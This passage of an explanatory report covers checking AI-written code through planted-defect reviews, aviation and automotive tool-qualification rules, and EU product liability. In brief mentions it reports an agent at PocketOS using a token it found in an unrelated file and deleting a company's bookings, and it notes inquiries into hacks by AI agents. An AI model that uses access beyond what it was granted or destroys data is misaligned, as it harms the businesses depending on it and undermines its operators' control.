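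Besides taking snapshots of the agent's official permissions, the company needs to search regularly for passwords and tokens in places the agent can read. PocketOS's agent found its token in an unrelated file, and a snapshot of the permissions its owner meant it to have would have missed that. Snapshots take little work once automated, but attackers would find them useful, so the company has to protect them. They become a formality when nobody compares them with the policy, or when someone rewrites the policy every year to match the current settings.

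### Measuring review with planted defects

These records concern individual changes, but an organisation also needs to know how good its reviewers usually are. It cannot tell from the number of defects they find, because nobody knows how many they missed. One solution is to plant known defects among the real ones, which is called defect seeding.

Suppose a company plants 20 defects in the changes it sends to review over three months. The reviewers find 14 of them, or 70%. They also find 21 real defects. If real defects are as hard to find as planted ones, those 21 are about 70% of the real total:

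estimated real defects = 21 / 0.70 = 30

So about 9 real defects got past review. In the next three months, the reviewers again find 21 real defects but only 7 of the 20 planted ones.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Planted defects found | 14 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Estimated detection rate | 70% | 35% |
| Real defects found | 21 | 21 |
| Estimated real defects | 30 | 60 |
| Estimated real defects missed | 9 | 39 |

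The planted defects suggest that review has become half as effective and that the code now contains twice as many defects. A manager who counted only real defects would miss both changes, because reviewers found 21 in each quarter. The company could look for a cause of each change. For example, the reviewers may have had a heavier workload, and the agent may have been given a new model or harder tasks.

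These estimates are rough. With only 20 planted defects, finding 14 is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 48% to 85%, which would mean between about 25 and 44 real defects. Combining results from several quarters helps, as long as conditions stay the same. The assumption that planted and real defects are equally hard to find matters even more. If the reviewers found 70% of the planted defects but only half the real ones, there were 42 real defects and they missed 21. People tend to plant defects that are easy to insert, like a wrong number, whereas the hospital's program lacked a line it needed. A company can plant that kind of defect by removing a necessary line from a correct change. It can also draw ideas from defects that its past reviews missed.

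A team can also test review on old defects instead of planting new ones. Cafe Bedouin, in *The Tag They Had to Invent*, reports that Sashiko, an automated review system used on kernel code, is said to find 53.6% of a set of bugs that people later had to fix. Human reviewers had let all of these through, which makes the bugs more realistic than planted ones. But the set leaves out every bug that people caught, so the figure cannot show that Sashiko is better than human reviewers. The figure also does not measure false alarms, and a model may have seen some of the fixes in its training data.

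Planted defects take time to prepare, waste some of the reviewers' time and could reach a live system if somebody forgets to remove them, so the release system should block any change that still contains one. Reviewers should know that the company plants defects, but not when. The practice loses its value if the same few defects keep appearing, or if managers use the results to score individual reviewers, who then start looking for planted defects at the expense of real ones. The method also works for permissions. Someone can occasionally request an overly powerful role in a test account and see whether a colleague refuses.

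### A completed sign-off record

Suppose the pump manufacturer repairs its update for hourly orders and uses all these practices. The release manager's record might look like this invented example.

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Number 8, version 3: hourly orders must run at the correct rate at order entry, after a syringe change, after a restart and on battery power. M. Okafor, infusion nurse, 2 November |
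| Request and files | The harness saved the full request and the 14 files it gave the model, including the syringe calculation |
| Tools | Model A, version 4.1; coding tool B, version 2.8; standard requests gave normal results that week |
| Saved versions | The first draft gave a wrong rate after a restart. The developer, L. Brandt, corrected this before review |
| Independent tests | S. Ito wrote 12 tests from the requirement on 4 November, before any code existed. The first draft passed 11 and the approved version passed 12 |
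| Code review | R. Shah, pump software engineer, spent 50 minutes tracing every place where the pump calculates a rate |
| Clinical check | J. Lind, children's nurse, worked out ten sample orders by hand. All ten matched the pump's rates |
| Bench test | T. Novak, technician, tested the approved build on a real pump. The rate stayed correct after a syringe change and a restart |
| Reviewers' detection rate | 14 of 20 planted defects last quarter |
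| Permissions | The agent could edit code and run tests but could not release. This matched the policy of 1 November |
| Not tested | Battery power, because the test equipment was out of service |
| Sign-off | P. Adeyemi, release manager, had the authority to refuse. Accepted for one ward on 16 November, on condition that the pumps stay plugged in. The previous version is ready to restore |

A week later, a nurse unplugs a pump to move a patient, and the rate goes wrong. The saved versions show that the fault was already in the first draft. The requirement mentioned battery power and the model had the relevant files, so this was probably a model failure. The company can check this by giving the same request to other people. The independent tests either did not cover battery power or did not reproduce it realistically. Adeyemi, who knew that nobody had tried it on a real pump, relied on a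 condition that the ward had to follow. The investigator next has to find out whether anyone had told the nurse about that condition.

Few entries can establish a cause on their own. To confirm a model failure, for instance, reviewers need evidence that, at a minimum, the draft was faulty, the requirement was adequate and the set of files was complete.

| Entry | What it could help confirm | What it could help rule out |
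|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A specification fault, if it leaves out the situation that went wrong | A specification fault, if it clearly covers that situation |
| Request and files | A harness failure, if the tool dropped a file; an organisational one, if the developer left out a necessary instruction | Missing information, if everything necessary was there |
| Tools | An organisational failure, if someone used a model the company had not approved | An unapproved or visibly altered model |
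| Saved versions | A model failure, if the fault is in the first draft and the information was adequate | The model's first draft as the source, if that draft was correct |
| Independent tests | An organisational failure, if someone released code that had failed one | An ignored test failure, if the released version passed them all |
| Code review | A missed defect, if the fault is in something the reviewer traced | An unqualified or rushed reviewer, if the competence and time were adequate |
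| Clinical check | An organisational failure, if nobody with clinical knowledge checked the doses | Lack of clinical knowledge, if a nurse checked the kind of order that went wrong |
| Bench test | An organisational failure, if someone skipped a required test | A fault in the situations tested, if the ward had the same build and equipment |
| Reviewers' detection rate | Too much reliance on review, if the rate was known to be low | A general decline in review, if the rate had stayed steady |
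| Permissions | An organisational failure, if they exceeded the policy; a harness or platform failure, if the agent got past them | Loosened permissions, if they matched the policy |
| Not tested | A risk that the organisation knowingly accepted | The claim that nobody could have known about the gap |
| Sign-off | An organisational failure, if the signer lacked evidence, competence or authority | An unauthorised release, if the version on the ward is the one accepted |

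## How do safety standards and the law divide the burden between a tool and its user?

The pump manufacturer in these examples decided for itself which checks to run and which records to keep. Companies that build software for aircraft and cars have less freedom. Engineers in both industries relied on tools they could not fully trust long before language models, such as compilers, which translate programmers' code into instructions a processor can run. The industries' standards set out when a company has to show that a tool works and when it can check the tool's output instead.

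Liability law determines who must compensate an injured person, and a court can sometimes decide that without establishing whether the model or the organisation caused the injury.

### Aviation: verify the output or qualify the tool

DO-178C is a guidance document for developing aircraft software, and its companion DO-330 covers the tools developers use. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognises both as an acceptable way, but not the only one, to show that software meets FAA rules.

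Qualifying a tool means gathering evidence that it neither introduces nor hides errors in a particular project. DO-178C requires activities such as checking source code against the design. *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an informal user-group paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, explains that a company must qualify a tool it uses to eliminate, reduce or automate one of these activities, unless people verify the output independently of the tool.

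A compiler could put a fault into an aircraft's software, but companies typically don't qualify their compilers because they test the compiled program. A program that turns engineers' diagrams into source code faces stricter rules if nobody reviews that code. For the most critical software, it must meet the 76 objectives of the highest of five qualification levels. Most tools can miss an error but cannot introduce one, so they need only the lowest level, which has 14 objectives and requires no evidence about how the tool was developed.

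Because a coding agent can introduce errors, a company that wanted to skip the required review of the agent's code in the most critical software would have to meet the 76 objectives. The vendor would hold much of the evidence about how the model was developed. Verifying the code is likely to be far more practical, but tests that the agent wrote for its own code would not be independent of the tool.

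The company could not avoid the problem by having the agent write a code generator that then writes the flight software. In another paper, the Forum for Aeronautical Software explains that at the four higher levels, a tool used to build or verify another tool also needs qualification if nobody verifies its output.

### Road vehicles: would somebody catch the error?

ISO 26262 is the safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles. Under part 8, a company rates each use of a tool in two ways.

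The first rating is tool impact. Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch, in *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*, reduce it to whether a failure of the tool could put a safety-related fault into the product or cause people to miss one. The rating is TI1 if it could do neither, and TI2 otherwise.

The second rating is tool error detection (TD). Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* defines TD1 as a high degree of confidence that something will prevent or detect wrong output from the tool, and TD2 as a medium degree. TD3 covers everything else. The two ratings combine to give a tool confidence level (TCL), as the online guide *Tools, Integration, and ISO 26262 Ecosystem* explains.

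| | TD1 (high confidence) | TD2 (medium confidence) | TD3 (all other cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 (no possible effect on safety) | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 (possible effect) | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool needs qualification at TCL2 or TCL3 but not at TCL1. The suitable methods depend on how strict the product's safety target is.

Wildmoser and colleagues describe a program that compresses files for a software release. It could corrupt a file, so its impact is TI2. But if staff unpack the archive and compare every file with the original, they will probably notice the error, and the program may not need qualification. The level depends as much on the surrounding process as on the tool. *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification*, a blog post by Siemens, which sells such tools, therefore calls it misleading to say that a tool has "achieved" a level.

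Suppose a carmaker asks a coding agent to let drivers close the windows with the key. The existing software reverses a window that meets resistance, to avoid crushing a child's hand. The agent's new code closes the windows without that safeguard. The table shows how the carmaker might have rated the agent under three ways of working.

| How the carmaker checks the agent's code | Ratings | Confidence level |
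|---|---|---|
| Engineers write tests from the requirement before seeing the code, and technicians obstruct a real window for every way of closing it | TI2, TD1 | TCL1 |
| One engineer reviews the code and runs the existing tests | TI2, TD2 at best | TCL2 |
| The agent writes its own tests and a developer approves the result | TI2, TD3 | TCL3 |

The agent is the same in all three rows. The ratings are a matter of judgement, because the definitions contain no percentages, and Siemens considers the detection rating subjective. Measurements can still make a rating more or less believable. In a test by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed only 39% of silent defects, so a carmaker that relied on a similar review could hardly claim high confidence. The carmaker could plant defects to measure how many its own review catches.

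To rate detection, the company first has to list what the tool might get wrong. Wildmoser and colleagues describe two methods. One examines the tool's internal functions, which is hard with a language model. The other examines the output and applies cues such as "too many", "too few" and "wrong" to each part of it. For the window software, "too few" might lead someone to ask what would happen if one way of closing the window lacked the resistance check, which would be an obvious case to test.

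### When a defect escapes full verification

A company that does not qualify its agent because it verifies all the output has undertaken to catch the agent's errors with its own checks. If an omission by the agent then lets the window trap a child's hand, either the staff skipped a check that the company relied on, or the check could not find this kind of fault. The omission may still be a model failure, but the escaped defect is also a verification failure.

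That conclusion does not hold when the requirement itself is deficient. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, points out that a checking program can correctly apply a written specification that leaves out part of what people need. If the carmaker's requirement for closing the windows with the key never mentioned obstructions, the code could pass every test of that requirement and still trap a hand, and the fault would be in the specification.

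A verification failure also does not prove that the company was careless, because even checks that justify high confidence occasionally miss an error. An investigator has to find out whether the company did the checks it described and had good reason to expect them to work. If it rated its confidence in detecting errors as high without any evidence, that rating was an organisational failure.

### Tools that vary and change without notice

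The ISO table does not account for how often a tool makes mistakes. That matters little for a mature compiler, whose errors are rare, but language models make mistakes routinely. If one agent makes four times as many serious errors as another, about four times as many will escape the same checks, yet both agents could be classified as TCL1. A vendor therefore cannot cite the customer's strong checks as proof that the agent's quality made no difference.

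Variation between runs causes less trouble for a company that checks each output. Tan notes that a deterministic checker, which always gives the same answer for the same input, can assess a piece of work however it was produced. Variation is a bigger problem for a company that wants to test the tool in advance and trust it afterwards. If a tool makes no errors in *n* independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. This is because, at an error rate of *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials is

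(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 perfect trials, the agent might still make a serious error in 1% of changes. Over 2,000 similar changes, that would mean about 20 serious errors.

Even this limited assurance holds only while the tool and the type of work stay the same. If the vendor replaces the model two months later, the 300 trials will have tested a tool that the carmaker no longer has. The FAA recommends an analysis when someone changes a previously qualified tool or the environment it runs in, and the company may have to verify or qualify the tool again. Siemens says a certificate cannot cover "all future versions" of a tool.

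These rules depend on somebody knowing about the change, but a vendor may update the model or the harness without renaming it. A carmaker can ask the vendor to keep the version fixed and give advance notice of updates. If the vendor refuses, checking each output is safer than relying on past tests of the agent.

A second model may not be an independent check on the first, even if it comes from another company. Tan cites research by Kim and colleagues on more than 350 language models, which found substantially correlated errors. The larger, more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different providers. A carmaker therefore can't justify a TD1 rating by showing that two models agree unless it has measured how often they are wrong together.

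Aviation bodies have worked mainly on AI that forms part of an aviation system. Tan describes a 2024 concept paper from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, which classifies applications by how much authority the human user keeps. A joint standard for developing machine-learning components, ED-324/ARP6983, is still a draft. The older tool rules fit a coding agent more closely, because the model stays on the ground and only the code it wrote goes into the aircraft.

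Tan proposes that a company choose a method of control for each task, which might be a deterministic check, statistical testing, a person's judgement, an established tool without AI, or no AI at all. Tan tried this on a structural analysis of part of a wing spar, a main beam in an aircraft's wing. An AI model wrote the program that generated the spar's shape, and the program passed all 23 predetermined checks. Conventional software then calculated the stresses. The results looked favourable, but there was too little evidence that the calculation was fine-grained enough, so some criteria did not pass automatically and went to an engineer.

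Tan, who wrote the framework, ran this single demonstration and does not claim that it proves the structure safe. It does illustrate the useful practice of deciding beforehand what happens when evidence is missing. Without such a rule, a manager under pressure can treat a good-looking result as a pass.

### Liability without fault in the European Union

Suppose the window injures a child in Germany. The *Directive on liability for defective products and repealing Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024) replaces rules from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*). The German parliament scheduled its vote on the national version for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*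 (Nicolas, 2026) reports that it passed and takes effect on 9 December.

Under the directive, the child's family normally has to prove that the car was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The family does not have to show that anyone at the carmaker was careless, so the carmaker could be liable even if it reviewed the code diligently.

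Software now expressly counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects. If a volunteer introduced a defect into the Linux kernel, a pump manufacturer that used the kernel could therefore be liable for it, but the volunteer would not be.

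The hospital might count as a manufacturer too. The directive's definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and it treats products made for a publicly funded service as part of a commercial activity. If the hospital instead bought its dosing program and modified it substantially, it could become liable as the manufacturer of the modified version. Whether adding support for pounds counts as a substantial modification would depend on product safety rules and on how much the change altered the risk.

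The directive covers only certain losses, and only people, not companies, can claim for them. The table shows how these rules apply to some examples, assuming that a defective product caused the harm and came onto the EU market after the starting date.

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong dose injures a child | Yes | Personal injury |
| An agent destroys someone's family photographs | Yes, unless the owner can restore them at no cost | Private data |
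| An agent deletes a car rental company's bookings, as at PocketOS | No | Professional data |
| Customers lose money because an online shop is down | No | Purely financial loss |

Many of the best-known failures of coding agents resemble the last two rows. The companies and customers affected would have to rely on their contracts or on other laws. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves clients to bear the losses from its AI agent. A company that sells an agent under its own brand would be liable without fault for injuries the agent caused, but not for money the agent lost.

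### Could the injured child claim against the coding tool's vendor?

The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the whole product, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either. But the vendor of a coding agent could argue that it supplied no component, since the carmaker developed the window software. The directive also treats "the mere source code of software" as information, not a product.

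The child's family could reply that the agent is itself software, and therefore a product, and that it was defective. A passage in the directive's introduction supports them, since it would keep manufacturers liable for harm if they design a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. A court would still have to decide how much safety people can expect from an agent whose mistakes its customers are supposed to catch. The existence of a better model would not alone prove that this one was defective.

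If a court did treat the vendor as a component maker, the vendor would have a defence similar to the test for model failure. A component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect was due to the design of the whole product or to the instructions that product's manufacturer gave it. The vendor could argue that the request was inadequate, and the saved request and files would be important evidence.

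When a product is defective, another party's act or omission does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person, so the carmaker's poor checking would not reduce what the vendor owes the family. The injured person's own negligence can reduce that liability, for example if she failed to install a safety update. Liability here does not depend on choosing between model and organisation, because a party that made one necessary contribution to the injury may have to pay for all of it.

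### What vendors' terms can and cannot do

The policies Treude compared make users responsible for a coding tool's output. Some vendors of conventional engineering tools also use disclaimers. Siemens warns that some vendors make the customer confirm all the evidence that a tool works, and it advertises that it is willing to take responsibility for such evidence itself.

Under the directive, no contract can limit or exclude a company's liability towards an injured person. If the vendor is liable to the child, a clause in the carmaker's contract cannot prevent her claim. A warning also cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

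The terms matter more in disputes between the companies. A carmaker that has paid the family may try to recover the money from the vendor if the vendor is also liable, and national law governs that claim. The directive expressly allows a manufacturer that uses software from a small software company as a component to agree not to make such a claim against that company. The manufacturer then bears the cost of a defect even if an investigation finds that the software caused the entire failure.

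A court might also consider what a vendor says about its product outside its terms, because a product's presentation is relevant to the safety that people can expect from it. For Cursor, this could include its description of automatic approvals, which Farrag and Saber examined.

### When a court can decide without knowing the cause

An injured child's family does not have the carmaker's logs. If the family presents enough evidence to make its claim plausible, a court can order the carmaker to disclose relevant evidence and, if necessary, to present it in a form the family can understand. The directive also lets courts presume some of what the family would otherwise have to prove.

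A court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product broke a mandatory rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely. In a claim about an AI system, they can rely on this rule without explaining how the system works. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

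The carmaker might therefore lose because it withheld its logs, even if those logs would have shown that the window software was sound. Such a judgment would settle who pays but would be weak evidence of what went wrong.

Deleting logs early is also a poor way to avoid liability. The carmaker cannot disclose a record it no longer has, but without it the carmaker may be unable to rebut a presumption. If the law required the product to record information about its operation and the product had no means of doing so, the court must presume a defect.

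The carmaker might argue that nobody could have found the fault. Whatever the carmaker itself knew, that defence succeeds only if the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time would not have revealed the fault, and member states can restrict the defence further. If three of twelve reviewers had found the missing resistance check in a blind re-review, the defence would almost certainly fail, even though the same result would help to excuse the engineer who missed it.

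Because the directive does not apply until 9 December 2026, no court has yet ruled on AI-written code under it. Nicolas expects the first judgments to clarify when a software fault entitles someone to compensation. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission is looking into hacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. That inquiry concerns what the agents did, not defects in code they wrote for customers.

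The Commission also proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022, but withdrew them in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In an October 2026 debate, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules to make AI companies liable for harm their models cause. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.
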